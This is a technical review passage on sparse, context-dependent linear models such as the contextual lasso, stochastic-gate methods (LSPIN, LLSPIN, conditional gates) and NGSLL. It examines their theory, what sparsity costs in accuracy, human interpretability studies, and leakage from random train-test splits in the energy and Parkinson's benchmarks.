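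*Fitting sparse high-dimensional varying-coefficient models with Bayesian regression tree ensembles* (Ghosh, Bhogale and Deshpande, 2025) allows far more explanatory features than cases. Its method represents each coefficient function as a sum of decision trees and returns a probability distribution over these functions. The paper proves that the method's error shrinks at nearly the best rate any method could achieve. The total number of explanatory features enters this rate only through its logarithm, so going from 1,000 features to 2,000 raises that factor by 10%. Among the contextual features, only those that influence a coefficient affect the rate. But in this theory an irrelevant feature has a coefficient of zero in every context, so the theory doesn't cover an elevator premium that exists only in the suburbs.

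A comparable theorem for the contextual lasso would probably describe the best network that meets the budget, which gradient descent may not find.

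## Setting coefficients to zero with learned gates

In the contextual lasso, the soft thresholding that removes weak features also shrinks the coefficients of strong ones. A gate separates these two effects. It is a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a feature's coefficient, so a gate of 0 removes the feature and a gate of 1 leaves its coefficient unchanged. If sⱼ is the gate for feature j and ηⱼ is its dense coefficient, the linear model uses

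βⱼ = sⱼ · ηⱼ.

Gated networks differ mainly in which inputs determine the gates and in whether ηⱼ also changes from case to case.

### Why a yes-or-no choice blocks training

Ideally, every gate would be exactly 0 or 1, and the penalty would be the number of open gates. But 50 features allow 2⁵⁰ (about 10¹⁵) patterns of open and closed gates, which is too many to try, and each case may need a different pattern. Gradient training can't search among them either. Suppose a network computes a score for each gate, and the gate opens when its score is above zero. Raising the score from −0.30 to −0.29 leaves the gate closed and the prediction unchanged. The slope is therefore zero, which doesn't indicate whether a higher score would help. At a score of exactly zero, the gate jumps and the slope is undefined.

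A random gate restores the slope. Suppose the gate is open with probability π, the error is A when it is open and B when it is closed, and each open gate costs λ. The expected total is

π(A + λ) + (1 − π)B,

and its slope with respect to π is A + λ − B. Training therefore raises π whenever the feature lowers the error by more than λ.

The expected error is an average over all the patterns, and with many features there are too many to compute it exactly, so training has to estimate it from random draws. If the gates in each draw are either 0 or 1, standard estimators of the slope, such as REINFORCE, vary so much that they need many draws. *Locally Sparse Neural Networks for Tabular Biomedical Data* (Yang, Lindenbaum and Kluger, 2021) therefore also allows gate values between 0 and 1.

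### The clipped Gaussian gate

Yutaro Yamada and colleagues introduced this kind of stochastic gate in 2020, with one gate per feature for the whole dataset. Yang and colleagues gave every case its own gates. Their model, LSPIN, has a gating network that takes all the features of a case and outputs a gate parameter μⱼ(x) between −1 and 1 for each feature. During training, the gate is

sⱼ = max(0, min(1, 0.5 + μⱼ(x) + εⱼ)),

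where εⱼ is random noise from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. The formula cuts off anything below 0 or above 1, so the gate can be exactly closed or exactly open. In between, raising μⱼ by 0.01 raises the gate by 0.01, and this gives training its slope.

The gate is open, at least partly, when 0.5 + μⱼ + εⱼ is above zero. If Φ(a) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below a, then

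P(sⱼ > 0) = Φ((μⱼ + 0.5) / σ).

The sum of these probabilities over all the features is the expected number of open gates for the case. LSPIN multiplies this number by a penalty strength λ and adds the average over the cases to the prediction error. Unlike an actual count, the expected count changes smoothly with the gate parameters. With σ = 0.5, the gate behaves as follows:

| Gate parameter μ | Probability of being open | Probability of being fully open | Gate after training |
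|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.16 | 0.001 | 0 |
| −0.5 | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0 |
| 0 | 0.84 | 0.16 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.98 | 0.50 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.999 | 0.84 | 1 |

The last column leaves out the noise, as LSPIN does when it makes predictions. Any gate parameter of −0.5 or less then gives an exact zero.

Yang and colleagues chose σ = 0.5 because of how training begins. The gate parameters start near zero, where the slope of the expected count is

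(1 / (σ√(2π))) · exp(−1 / (8σ²)).

The penalty's initial slope is about 0.00001 for σ = 0.1, 0.48 for σ = 0.5 and 0.19 for σ = 2, and it is largest at exactly σ = 0.5. With much less noise, the penalty would hardly affect the gates at first, and even useless features could stay in. Once a gate is firmly open, the penalty barely affects it. At μ = 1 the slope is only 0.009, so a useful feature can keep its full coefficient.

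The noise also pushes gates towards 0 or 1, because a half-open gate's value varies more. The variance is about 0.13 at μ = 0 but only 0.02 at μ = −1 or 1, and under squared error it adds to the expected error of any feature with a nonzero coefficient. On four simulated classification problems, between 0.6% and 3.5% of the gates for test cases were strictly between 0 and 1.

A closed gate can also reopen. At μ = −1, it still opens in 16% of the training draws, and those draws provide evidence of whether the feature would help. In the contextual lasso, by contrast, a coefficient of zero gets no direct training signal.

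### Case-specific gates with shared coefficients

LSPIN passes the gated features to an ordinary neural network, so it has no coefficients to read. Its linear version, LLSPIN, replaces that network with a linear model whose coefficients θⱼ are the same for every case:

βⱼ(x) = θⱼ · sⱼ(x).

Yang and colleagues illustrate this with two groups of cases:

group 1: y = −2x₁ + x₂ − 0.5x₃

group 2: y = −0.5x₃ + x₄ − 2x₅.

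The shared coefficients (−2, 1, −0.5, 1, −2) fit both groups if the gates are (1, 1, 1, 0, 0) in the first and (0, 0, 1, 1, 1) in the second. The data don't include a group label, but the features are centred on 1 in one group and on −1 in the other, so the gating network can infer the group. LLSPIN found the right features when trained on 10 cases, but missed one feature in the second group when trained on six.

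The example works because x₃ has the same coefficient in both groups. LLSPIN's gates are never negative, so θ₃ · s₃ can't be −0.5 in one group and +0.5 in the other. When Yang and colleagues changed the coefficient to +0.5 in the second group, they had to switch to the nonlinear LSPIN, which selected the right features and predicted almost perfectly but doesn't produce a linear model. An analyst could in principle enter x₃ twice, with a negative coefficient on one copy and a positive one on the other, and use the gates to select one for each group. But this allows only as many different values as there are copies.

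LLSPIN also uses every feature both as context and as an explanatory feature, so a change in xⱼ can open or close any of the gates. The coefficient θⱼ is the slope of the prediction only while the gates stay the same.

### Similar gates for similar cases

A flexible gating network might select very different features for two nearly identical cases. LSPIN can include a second penalty to prevent this,

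λ₂ Σᵢₖ Kᵢₖ ‖sᵢ − sₖ‖²,

where sᵢ is the list of gates for case i, and Kᵢₖ is a similarity score that the analyst defines, such as a number that falls from 1 towards 0 as the distance between the cases grows. If two cases have the gates (1, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 0), the squared distance is 1. The penalty is then 0.9λ₂ if the similarity is 0.9, but only 0.01λ₂ if it is 0.01.

Unlike the localized lasso, LSPIN needs the similarities only during training, because the trained gating network computes the gates for new cases without them. Each case gets its own noise, so two cases with identical gate parameters still receive slightly different gates. This difference is smallest when the gates are firmly open or closed, so the second penalty also discourages half-open gates.

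On handwritten digits, the similarity penalty made LLSPIN's selections more consistent between similar images. A measure of how much the selections differ fell from 0.294 to 0.098, while accuracy fell only from 98.26% to 98.18%. Yang and colleagues used the penalty in just one other experiment, on brain cells, where they reversed it to make the gates of dissimilar cells differ more. LLSPIN then selected the known marker gene for each of two cell types, but this result is partly due to the reversed penalty, which rewards different selections for different cells.

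The number of open gates can vary from case to case. In a blood cell dataset with 2,000 genes, LLSPIN typically selected about 18 genes per cell, but it selected more than 200 for 8.6% of the training cells. Yang and colleagues take this as a sign of possible overfitting on those cells.

### Choosing exactly K features

*Neural Generators of Sparse Local Linear Models* (Yoshikawa and Iwata, 2020) introduces NGSLL, which keeps exactly K features for every case. This suits readers who want every explanation to have the same length. The context z is the original input, such as a sentence, and the explanatory features x are a simpler version, such as a list of which words the sentence contains. A network takes z as input and outputs a dense vector of coefficients, one for each word in the vocabulary. "Funny" can therefore have a positive coefficient in praise of a comedy and a negative one in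 a complaint about an actor, whereas a fixed linear model of word counts gives it the same coefficient in both.

To choose the K features, NGSLL turns the squares of the dense coefficients into probabilities with a softmax,

πⱼ = exp(ηⱼ²) / Σᵢ exp(ηᵢ²).

For η = (2, −1, 0.5), the probabilities are about 0.93, 0.05 and 0.02. Squaring removes the sign, as taking the absolute value would, but is also smooth at zero.

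A standard trick draws a feature with these probabilities. It adds random Gumbel noise, −log(−log u) with u uniform between 0 and 1, to each log πⱼ and picks the largest sum. But picking the largest has no useful slope, so NGSLL uses the Gumbel-softmax, which replaces the pick with

gⱼ = exp((log πⱼ + noiseⱼ)/τ) / Σᵢ exp((log πᵢ + noiseᵢ)/τ).

A lower temperature τ brings the result closer to a single choice. Without the noise, τ = 1 would return the original probabilities of 0.93, 0.05 and 0.02, while τ = 0.1 would give almost exactly (1, 0, 0).

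NGSLL draws K times, masking the chosen feature after each draw so that it can't be picked again, and adds up the results. If the first draw picks feature 1 in the example, the remaining probabilities are 0.68 for feature 2 and 0.32 for feature 3. If the second draw picks feature 2, the combined gate is close to (1, 1, 0), and the coefficients are close to (2, −1, 0). The model also masks words that don't appear in the sentence. A softmax never outputs an exact zero for an unmasked feature, so getting coefficients of exactly zero requires rounding the gates to 0 or 1.

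The draws are made one after another, so the time per case grows with K. On small images of digits, it rose from 2.6 milliseconds for K = 1 to 10.8 milliseconds for K = 10.

### Why a small K is hard to train

If w is a weight in the network and we treat the gate as fixed, the training signal that reaches w through feature j is

∂βⱼ/∂w = gⱼ · ∂ηⱼ/∂w.

When gⱼ is zero, coefficient j gets no training signal through its own value. Yoshikawa and Iwata's digit images have 49 explanatory features, so with K = 1 only one of the 49 coefficients gets this signal from each case. Some signal can also pass through the gate, because the softmax has a slope, but that slope is nearly zero once one entry is close to 1 and the others are close to 0. In preliminary experiments, ordinary training with a very small K often reached a poor solution.

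Yoshikawa and Iwata therefore train in two phases. The coarse phase uses a larger K, such as 10, and a temperature of 1, so many coefficients receive a signal. Once the error stops falling, the fine phase continues from the same weights with the desired K and a temperature of 0.1. The contextual lasso's path of budgets also starts with many features and ends with few.

Training with the gates matters most when K is small. In a test that separated the digits 0–4 from 5–9, NGSLL with K = 1 classified 99.4% of the images correctly, compared with 96.7% for a version that trained without gates and kept only the largest coefficient at the end. With K = 5, the gap was 0.4 percentage points.

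The fixed K is also a limitation. Yoshikawa and Iwata used NGSLL to predict the type of answer a question requires. With K = 1, it selected informative words, such as "far" for a numerical answer. With a larger K, it kept these words but tended to add irrelevant ones, because it had to select exactly K words.

Thompson and colleagues describe NGSLL as a method that doesn't separate context from explanatory features. Its two inputs, the original and a simpler version of it, do have separate roles. But the simpler version is derived from the original, so the coefficients are no better determined than if the two inputs were the same.

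### Gates that depend on context alone

Sristi, Lindenbaum and colleagues (2023), in *Contextual Feature Selection with Conditional Stochastic Gates*, combined stochastic gates with a genuine split between context and explanatory features. A hypernetwork takes only the context and outputs the gate parameters:

sⱼ(z) = max(0, min(1, μⱼ(z) + εⱼ)).

This is LSPIN's gate with the 0.5 moved into the parameter, so the probability of being open is Φ(μⱼ(z)/σ).

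One of their tests is to tell the digits 4 and 9 apart in images rotated to eight angles. In upright images, the useful pixels are near the top, where a 9 is closed and a 4 is open. A method that selects pixels once for all angles keeps almost the whole image. When the gates depend on the angle, the selected pixels rotate with the digit. Images at the same angle share the same gates, so a reader can inspect one selection per angle. LLSPIN's gates can differ between any two images, so the reader would have to group the images and average their gates.

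The gated features go to a prediction network, which may be linear or nonlinear. If it is linear, the coefficients are θⱼ · sⱼ(z), and within a context each one is the slope of the prediction with respect to its feature. If it is nonlinear, the gates only show which features the network can use. In data on heart disease, with age and sex as the context, cholesterol became relevant at around age 50 for men and after 70 for women. But that prediction network had a hidden layer, so the gates don't show whether cholesterol raises the predicted risk, or by how much.

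A linear prediction network with shared θⱼ has the same limitation as LLSPIN, since a coefficient can't change sign. The weighted form fixes this by also outputting a weight wⱼ(z), which can be negative:

βⱼ(z) = θⱼ · wⱼ(z) · sⱼ(z).

With this version and a linear prediction network, Sristi and colleagues found that a nearby subway raises prices in central Beijing and lowers them on the outskirts. They suggest that access matters more in the centre and noise more further out.

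Sristi and colleagues describe the hypernetwork's last layer as a sigmoid, which only outputs numbers strictly between 0 and 1. Without noise, the gate equals the sigmoid's output, μⱼ(z), so it can be tiny but never exactly zero. In recordings from mouse neurons, they count a neuron as selected if its gate is above 0.5, a cut-off that the analyst has to choose. The sigmoid also keeps every gate's probability of being open above one half, so the expected number of open gates can't fall below half the number of features. A last layer that can output negative values would avoid both problems.

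The prediction network also doesn't receive the context directly. If prices differ between districts for reasons that no explanatory feature captures, the model has no intercept that varies with location to account for the difference. An analyst can add one in the weighted form by including a feature that always equals 1.

### What the theorems establish

Sristi and colleagues prove five theorems about conditional gates, most of which follow from simple arguments. One theorem is that replacing yes-or-no gates with random ones doesn't change the best solution. For any single gate, the expected total is π(A + λ) + (1 − π)B, where π is the probability that the gate is open, A and B are the losses with it open and closed, and λ is the penalty for opening it. This is a straight line in π, so its minimum is at π = 0 or π = 1. The theorem justifies random gates that are either fully open or closed,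 but it doesn't cover the clipped Gaussian gates that the method trains, and it doesn't show that gradient descent finds the best solution.

Two other theorems compare nested models. The best conditional gates do at least as well as the best gates that are the same in every context, because a hypernetwork can output constants. The weighted form does at least as well as the unweighted one, because its weights can be constant. Both results concern the best achievable value of the training objective, so a more flexible model can still overfit and predict new cases less well. The first comparison also leaves out prediction networks that receive the context as an additional input. Conditional gates may do worse than such a network when the context affects the outcome directly.

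According to the remaining two theorems, the best shared gate in linear regression is the average of the best conditional gates. A small example contradicts this for random gates. Suppose that, depending on the context, y = x₁ in half of the cases and y = 0 in the other half, and that x₁ has mean 0 and variance 1 in both. The best conditional gates are 1 and 0, which average 0.5. Without the context, a fully open gate with a coefficient of 0.5 gives a squared error of 0.25, compared with 0.5 for a closed gate and at least 0.375 for a gate that is open half the time. The fully open gate is therefore the best choice for any λ below 0.25.

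The proof assumes that both models have the same θ, but in the example the shared model does better with a smaller θ. The averaging still holds there for the whole coefficient, since 0.5 is the average of 1 and 0. The version for Gaussian gates also treats μ as the gate's average value, but clipping changes that average. With σ = 0.5 and μ = 0, the average is about 0.2.

None of the five theorems shows that conditional gates select the right features, or how much data that would take.

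### Newer gated designs

Researchers have kept the stochastic gate but changed what it acts on. *Hybrid Autoencoders for Tabular Data* (2025) trains models to compress and reconstruct tables, using LSPIN's formula with the same noise level of 0.5. One part of the model is a decision tree with a separate gating network at each level, so a feature can matter at one depth and not at another. *GRAFT* (2026), a method for predicting survival times, returns to gates that are the same for all patients in order to find features that matter across the population. *Differentiable Sparsity via D-Gating* (2025) places gates on a network's first-layer weights, which also selects the same features for all cases.

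*A Human-Centric Approach to Explainable AI for Personalized Education* (2025) applies Gumbel-softmax gates to student data, selecting features separately for each student. On four courses, a constant L1 penalty on the gates was more stable than one that starts weak and grows during training. This is a little surprising because NGSLL needed a gradual approach, although NGSLL forces the number of features down to K, while a penalty lets it vary.

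A gate can also select a whole linear model instead of individual features. *Locally Interpretable Individualized Treatment Rules for Black-Box Decision Models* (2026) trains several linear models and assigns each patient to one of them. The prediction uses only the assigned model, while gradients pass through the softmax used to choose it, a technique called the straight-through estimator. Using a single model preserves its zero coefficients, which the averaging in contextual explanation networks can make nonzero, but all patients assigned to the same model have identical coefficients.

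Ofir Lindenbaum, who co-wrote the LSPIN and conditional gates papers, has since worked on a design without gates. The local elastic nets of Eisenberg and colleagues need no gating network, but they can select no features. On ten datasets, the local fit alone gave a nonzero explanation for only 68% of cases. Adding the model fitted to the whole dataset raised this to 100%.

### Gates compared with a projection

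The main argument for gates is that they don't shrink coefficients. Sristi and colleagues tested this on 1,000 simulated cases with 25 features, where y was x₁ + x₂ in one context and x₃ + x₄ in the other, plus noise. Conditional gates selected exactly the right two features in each context. The contextual lasso gave the right features the largest coefficients but left all 25 nonzero. This example shows a weakness of the L1 constraint, but it doesn't show that gates always select better. The contextual lasso found the right features in large simulations by Thompson and colleagues.

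Gates have a smaller bias of their own, which comes from the training noise. Consider a single feature whose true coefficient is b. If its gate has settled at some μ, the θ that minimises the expected squared error is

θ = b · E[s] / E[s²],

where E denotes the average over the noise. For LSPIN's gate with σ = 0.5, this is about 1.02b at μ = 1 and 1.11b at μ = 0.5. In both cases the gate is exactly 1 after training, so the final coefficient is 2% or 11% too large.

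The noise also lets irrelevant features in during training. One of Yang and colleagues' datasets has 4,862 features. Even if every gate parameter were at its minimum of −1, about 770 gates would open by chance in each draw, most of them only slightly. These gates all close when the noise is removed after training, so the linear model trains on somewhat different inputs from those it later receives. The projection layer has no noise, but its threshold depends on the other cases in the mini-batch.

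Tuning is harder with gates. The contextual lasso's path of budgets has a natural start and end, whereas the right penalty strength for gates depends on the scale of the prediction error. Yang and colleagues used 0.00001 in one simulation and searched between 1.33 and 1.35 in another and between 1 and 10 for several real datasets. Sristi and colleagues tried 49 combinations of penalty strength and learning rate, and they list tuning as a limitation of their method. However, unlike an L1 norm, the gate penalty doesn't directly depend on the units of measurement, because it counts features.

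At the edge of a region, soft thresholding brings a coefficient gradually to zero, while a gated coefficient tends to switch on or off over a short distance because training pushes gates away from intermediate values. Gates therefore suit a sharp boundary, such as a change in building rules between districts, but they can make a gradual change look abrupt.

### What may vary from case to case

The methods also allow different things to change between cases. The table assumes a linear prediction network for conditional gates.

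| Method | Which features | How many features | Values of the nonzero coefficients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lasso | fixed | fixed | fixed |
| LLSPIN | vary | varies | fixed, except where a gate is partly open |
| NGSLL | vary | fixed at K | vary |
| Conditional gates | vary | varies | fixed, except where a gate is partly open |
| Weighted conditional gates | vary | varies | vary |
| Contextual lasso | vary | varies | vary |

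In the Beijing model, shared coefficients with gates could roughly reproduce the floor coefficient, which is mostly zero outside the centre. The renovation coefficient varies across the whole city without reaching zero. LLSPIN and unweighted conditional gates could represent that variation only with partly open gates, which their training discourages. NGSLL could vary this coefficient, but it would have to use the same number of features in every district.

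## What sparsity costs in accuracy

Developers of these methods usually report the prediction error and the average number of nonzero coefficients for each dataset. Thompson and colleagues use the share of nonzero features as their measure of interpretability. The count is easy to compute, but only experiments with people can show how it relates to what a reader can do with the model.

### Do people understand shorter models better?

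*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Daniel Goldstein and colleagues, 2021) reports preregistered experiments with 3,800 participants. People estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a linear model that used either two features or eight. Some participants saw the coefficients and others saw only the predictions. Both models made the same predictions for the apartments shown, so any difference between the groups came from how the model was presented.

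In experiments by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, participants who saw the coefficients of a two-feature model were best at working out what the model would predict for a new apartment. But they didn't follow its predictions more closely than other participants did. Seeing the coefficients made people worse at correcting the model when it was badly wrong about an unusual apartment, and the researchers suspected information overload was the cause.

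In *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models* (2019), Dylan Slack and colleagues had 1,000 people calculate predictions by hand, and found that people were less accurate when the calculation took more arithmetic operations. A linear model takes one multiplication and one addition per feature, so going from 25 features to three reduces the operations from 50 to six. In *It's Just Not That Simple* (2022), Andrew Bell and colleagues measured how well people understood models in two public-policy settings. Simple models had no clear advantage over black boxes, partly because more information about a model sometimes confused people.

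The number of coefficients is therefore a fair measure of how easily a person can reproduce a prediction, but a poor guide to whether that person will make better decisions. Participants in the apartment experiments also worked with only one model and could get used to it. A coefficient network gives a different model in each context, so someone comparing two flats may have to compare two formulas. The average number of coefficients per case doesn't include that effort.

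### The contextual lasso on four real datasets

Thompson and colleagues tested the contextual lasso on the Beijing sales, the Parkinson's recordings and two other datasets. One has more than 19,000 energy readings from a house in Belgium. Its explanatory features are 25 temperature, humidity and weather measurements, and its context is the month, weekday and hour. The other has 39,643 articles from the news site Mashable. The task is to predict whether an article gets more than 1,400 shares, and the context is the article's category, such as business or technology.

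The table gives the relative loss, which is the prediction error divided by the error of an intercept-only model. The average number of explanatory features used is in brackets.

| Method | Energy (25 features) | Beijing prices (5) | Parkinson's (16) | News (51) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lasso | 0.690 (11.6) | 0.892 (5.0) | 0.885 (3.1) | 0.914 (22.4) |
| Deep network | 0.433 (25) | 0.515 (5) | 0.367 (16) | 0.903 (51) |
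| LassoNet | 0.423 (25.0) | 0.521 (5.0) | 0.263 (15.5) | 0.894 (50.7) |
| LLSPIN | 0.639 (24.5) | 0.729 (4.5) | not tested | 0.923 (51.0) |
| Coefficient network without projection | 0.387 (25) | 0.505 (5) | not tested | 0.906 (51) |
| Contextual lasso | 0.356 (2.8) | 0.498 (2.9) | 0.113 (1.6) | 0.906 (12.6) |

On the first three datasets, the contextual lasso has the lowest error and uses the fewest features. On the energy data, it uses 2.8 features on average, but the number follows a strong daily pattern. Between 10 pm and 6 am, the median share of nonzero coefficients is zero, so a typical night-time prediction uses no sensor. Thompson and colleagues suggest that little happens in the house at those hours.

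The last two rows give the best estimate of how sparsity affects accuracy, because the two models differ mainly in the projection layer. Adding the projection lowered the error on the energy data and slightly on the Beijing data, and left it unchanged on the news data, so by this measure sparsity did not reduce accuracy. However, the dense network had no penalty and relied on early stopping, so a dense network with a ridge penalty might have done better.

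### Why tuning hides the cost

These results are unlikely to show a large loss of accuracy because of how Thompson and colleagues tuned the contextual lasso. The tuning options included no constraint at all, so if removing features had increased the error on held-out data, tuning would have kept them. The model predicted best with the 2.8 features reported. A reader who insists on three features when the best model needs 10 will lose accuracy, and the table doesn't measure that loss.

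In Thompson and colleagues' experiments, the tuned LassoNet uses all 25 features in the energy data. Its accuracy drops substantially when they force it to be about as sparse as the contextual lasso, which suggests that sparsity can reduce accuracy.

Sristi and colleagues measured the loss of accuracy more directly by comparing methods at equal feature counts. In their test with rotated images of the digits 4 and 9, a network with the same gates for all angles reached 98.55% accuracy with 585 of 784 pixels, but only 91.47% with 218. The contextual lasso's accuracy fell only from 97.17% to 97.08% when its average went from 358 pixels to 218. Weighted conditional gates reached 98.69% with about 217 pixels.

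Removing features that must serve every context therefore lowers accuracy considerably, at least when the model isn't given the context. But the network with shared gates reached 98.34% accuracy with only 149 pixels when it received the rotation angle as an extra input. A nonlinear network can use the same pixels differently at each angle, so it doesn't need a different set of pixels for each angle.

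In a study of breast cancer survival, Yang and colleagues also varied the number of features the models could use. Their gated models were the most accurate with small subsets and performed about as well as the best alternatives with more than 28 features.

### When fewer features predict better

Removing features can improve predictions because every estimated coefficient adds some error of its own. Suppose the features are uncorrelated and standardised, the noise has variance σ², and n cases are available to estimate the coefficients in one context. Estimating a coefficient by least squares adds about σ²/n to the expected squared error on new cases. Dropping a feature whose true coefficient is b avoids this error but adds b². Dropping it therefore helps when

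b² < σ²/n.

With σ² = 1 and n = 100, dropping any feature whose coefficient is smaller than 0.1 in absolute value reduces the expected error. If only three of 25 features matter, the full model has an estimation error of about 0.25, and the correct three-feature model has one of about 0.03. With 10,000 cases these errors shrink to 0.0025 and 0.0003, and the difference hardly matters. A real method must also find the right three features, which introduces further mistakes.

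The result is different if many features have small effects. If all 25 coefficients equal 0.2, keeping only three adds 22 × 0.04 = 0.88 to the error, and more data does not reduce this added error.

The simulations by Thompson and colleagues follow the first pattern. They generated 10 or 50 explanatory features and made each one relevant only in a limited region of contexts, so on average a tenth of them were relevant to a case. The signal had variance 5 and the noise had variance 1, so even a perfect model would have a relative loss of 1/6.

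With 100 cases, the contextual lasso predicted about as well as most of its competitors. A dense version, the same network without the projection, was sometimes so inaccurate that Thompson and colleagues left it off the plots. As the sample grew towards 100,000, the contextual lasso became the most accurate method and selected almost exactly the right features. The dense version nearly matched its accuracy but still used every feature. The ordinary deep network came close in accuracy only in the largest samples.

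These data have exactly the structure that the contextual lasso assumes. In another simulation, Thompson and colleagues gave every context the same coefficients, and the ordinary lasso and LassoNet predicted better than the contextual lasso, so letting coefficients vary when they don't need to also reduces accuracy.

Yang and colleagues found the clearest benefit of sparsity on small datasets with thousands of features. They compared LLSPIN, which gates a linear model, with LSPIN, which gates a neural network. The table gives accuracy in per cent. "Shared gates" is a linear model that uses the same features for all cases, and XGBoost combines many decision trees, each correcting the errors of the previous ones.

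| Dataset | Training cases | LLSPIN | LSPIN | Shared gates | Lasso | XGBoost | Plain network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BASEHOCK | 379 | 91.6 | 89.4 | 89.4 | 74.5 | 90.4 | 56.5 |
| RELATHE | 271 | 82.0 | 80.6 | 69.9 | 58.7 | 76.8 | 55.4 |
| PCMAC | 369 | 81.5 | 78.5 | 85.1 | 68.1 | 83.9 | 54.4 |
| PBMC | 721 | 90.4 | 88.7 | 88.2 | 90.3 | 76.6 | 61.6 |
| COLON | 49 | 83.8 | 71.5 | 74.6 | 81.5 | 76.2 | 81.5 |
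| TOX-171 | 136 | 92.6 | 90.3 | 71.1 | 87.7 | 67.4 | 62.6 |

The linear version, LLSPIN, beats the nonlinear one on all six datasets, which surprised Yang and colleagues. They explain that with thousands of features, LLSPIN can still represent several linear relationships and is less likely to overfit. The plain network, which uses every feature, is barely better than guessing on the first three datasets, which have two classes each.

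Some of the differences are too small to mean much. The COLON test sets have only 13 patients, so LLSPIN's lead over the lasso there is about a third of a patient per test. Yang and colleagues also chose to make some of the training sets small. On BASEHOCK, RELATHE, PCMAC and PBMC, they trained on a fifth of the cases and tested on the rest. This is a fair way to study small samples, but it doesn't show which method would be most accurate with all the data. They also describe the datasets as biomedical, but BASEHOCK, RELATHE and PCMAC are collections of newsgroup posts.

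### What a linear model can't fit

Sparsity can't help if the relation within a context isn't linear. Sristi and colleagues demonstrated this with 20 features that are each +1 or −1 with equal probability. The outcome is x₁x₂ in the first context, x₂x₃ in the second and x₃x₄ in the third. Within the first context, the average product of x₁ and the outcome is

E[x₁ · x₁x₂] = E[x₂] = 0,

and the same is true of every other feature. Training with squared or logistic loss therefore pushes all the coefficients towards zero, whatever the penalty. The lasso, the contextual lasso and the contextual explanation network all classified between 50% and 51% of cases correctly, no better than a coin toss.

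Conditional gates with a nonlinear prediction network classified every case correctly, using an average of exactly three features. The same kind of network without gates reached about 72% accuracy, even when it received the context. Selecting features therefore helped a lot here, and the linear models failed because they were linear, not because they were sparse.

A second simulation separates the two effects more precisely. The outcome is max(0, a), where a is a weighted sum of two features, and the context determines which two and with what weights. The features are normally distributed, so if a has variance σ², the outcome has variance (1/2 − 1/(2π))σ² ≈ 0.341σ². The best straight line has a slope of 1/2 and captures σ²/4 of this. The highest possible R², the share of variance explained, is therefore

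0.25 / 0.341 ≈ 0.733

for any model that is linear within each context. The contextual lasso reached 0.732. It used 2.75 features on average instead of two, but the L1 penalty cost it almost nothing. Weighted conditional gates reached 0.996 because Sristi and colleagues gave their prediction network the same max(0, ·) operation that had generated the data.

Yang and colleagues saw the same reversal in their own simulations. On five artificial problems with interactions, LSPIN always beat LLSPIN, the linear version. It was between 8 and 15.5 percentage points more accurate on the four classification problems, and its squared error on the regression problem was 0.0019, compared with 0.4927 for LLSPIN. LLSPIN did better on the small real datasets, where overfitting was the greater danger, but worse when the outcome depended on interactions and nearly 2,000 cases were available.

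The mesomorphic networks of Kadra and colleagues can fit nonlinear relationships because they also use the linear model's features as the context that determines its weights. The researchers tested them on 35 classification datasets of 690 to 539,383 cases each and measured AUROC, which for two classes is the probability that the model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one.

Mesomorphic networks ranked significantly better than logistic regression and decision trees. They did not differ significantly from CatBoost, a method based on boosted trees, or from TabResNet, an ordinary deep network with nearly the same architecture. But the significance test compares average ranks and ignores the size of the differences. With default settings, switching from TabResNet to the mesomorphic network lowered the AUROC from 0.871 to 0.841 on one dataset and raised it from 0.778 to 0.816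 on another. On a dataset of 10,000 cases with 7,201 features, the mesomorphic network scored 0.817 and CatBoost 0.895.

With the same default settings, plain logistic regression beat the mesomorphic network on four of the five smallest datasets. On one of these, a credit-risk dataset with 1,000 cases, the network did better once both methods were tuned. Kadra and colleagues don't count the nonzero coefficients, so their benchmark measures the accuracy lost by making the output linear, not by making it sparse.

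Yoshikawa and Iwata tested NGSLL, a network that outputs a linear model with exactly K features for each case, on text, where word order can serve as the context. It labelled phrases as positive or negative, film-related sentences as subjective or objective, and questions by the type of answer they require. It was less accurate than an ordinary network of similar design on the phrases and questions, and about as accurate on the sentences. Using a small K often reduced accuracy only slightly, especially on the sentences and questions.

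NGSLL also beat the lasso at every K, but the comparison favours NGSLL. Yoshikawa and Iwata limited the lasso to K features by keeping only its K largest weights. With K = 1, the lasso apparently has to use the same word for every sentence, even though most sentences don't contain it, while NGSLL can choose a different word for each one.

### Test cases that resemble the training cases

Test accuracy is informative only if the test cases are as unfamiliar as the cases the model will be used on. Thompson and colleagues split the energy readings at random, with 60% for training and 20% each for tuning and testing. The house's sensors recorded every 10 minutes for about four and a half months. Each test reading therefore has an 84% chance (1 − 0.4²) that the reading just before or just after it is in the training set. Neighbouring readings have almost the same temperatures and often similar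 energy use.

The context makes the overlap worse. Five calendar months, seven weekdays and 24 hours give 840 combinations, with about 23 readings each. Since every hour contains six readings, a combination such as "March, Tuesday, 6 pm" covers only about four actual hours. The network can learn how much energy the house used in those hours and use that to predict test readings from the same hours. In real use, it would have to predict hours that haven't happened yet.

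The other methods had access to the same information, so the overlap doesn't by itself explain why the contextual lasso won. But it probably exaggerates the gap between the neural methods and the ordinary lasso, which is too rigid to memorise individual hours. Ivan Rubachev and colleagues found in *TabReD* (2024) that splitting data by time instead of at random changes how methods rank. Training on the first months and testing on the last would be a better test here.

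The problem is more serious in the Parkinson's data. The 5,875 recordings come from only 42 patients, and Thompson and colleagues split the data by recording rather than by patient, so each patient has on average 84 recordings in the training set and 28 in the test set. Clinicians scored each patient only three times during the six-month study, and the dataset's creators linearly interpolated the scores between visits. A test recording therefore has nearly the same score as the same patient's training recordings from a few days earlier or later.

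The contextual features, age and sex, nearly identify each patient. The 28 men and 14 women are aged between 36 and 85, so a given age and sex usually match only one or a few patients. A network that maps age and sex to coefficients and an intercept can therefore learn a separate model for almost every patient.

A simple calculation shows how far this could go. Suppose the patients' average scores have a standard deviation of 10, and each patient's own scores vary around that average with a standard deviation of 3. A model that recognises the patient and predicts the average, without using the voice at all, would have a relative loss of

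9 / (100 + 9) ≈ 0.08.

The contextual lasso's relative loss of 0.113 is therefore weak evidence that it can predict the disease from a voice. The same problem may explain why it uses only 1.6 voice measurements on average, since a model that can identify the patient can make good predictions with little information from the recording. The curve for turbulent noise, which is zero for women aged 70 but not for those aged 75, could also reflect differences between a few individual women. To find out how well the method works on new patients, researchers would have to keep all the recordings of some patients out of training.

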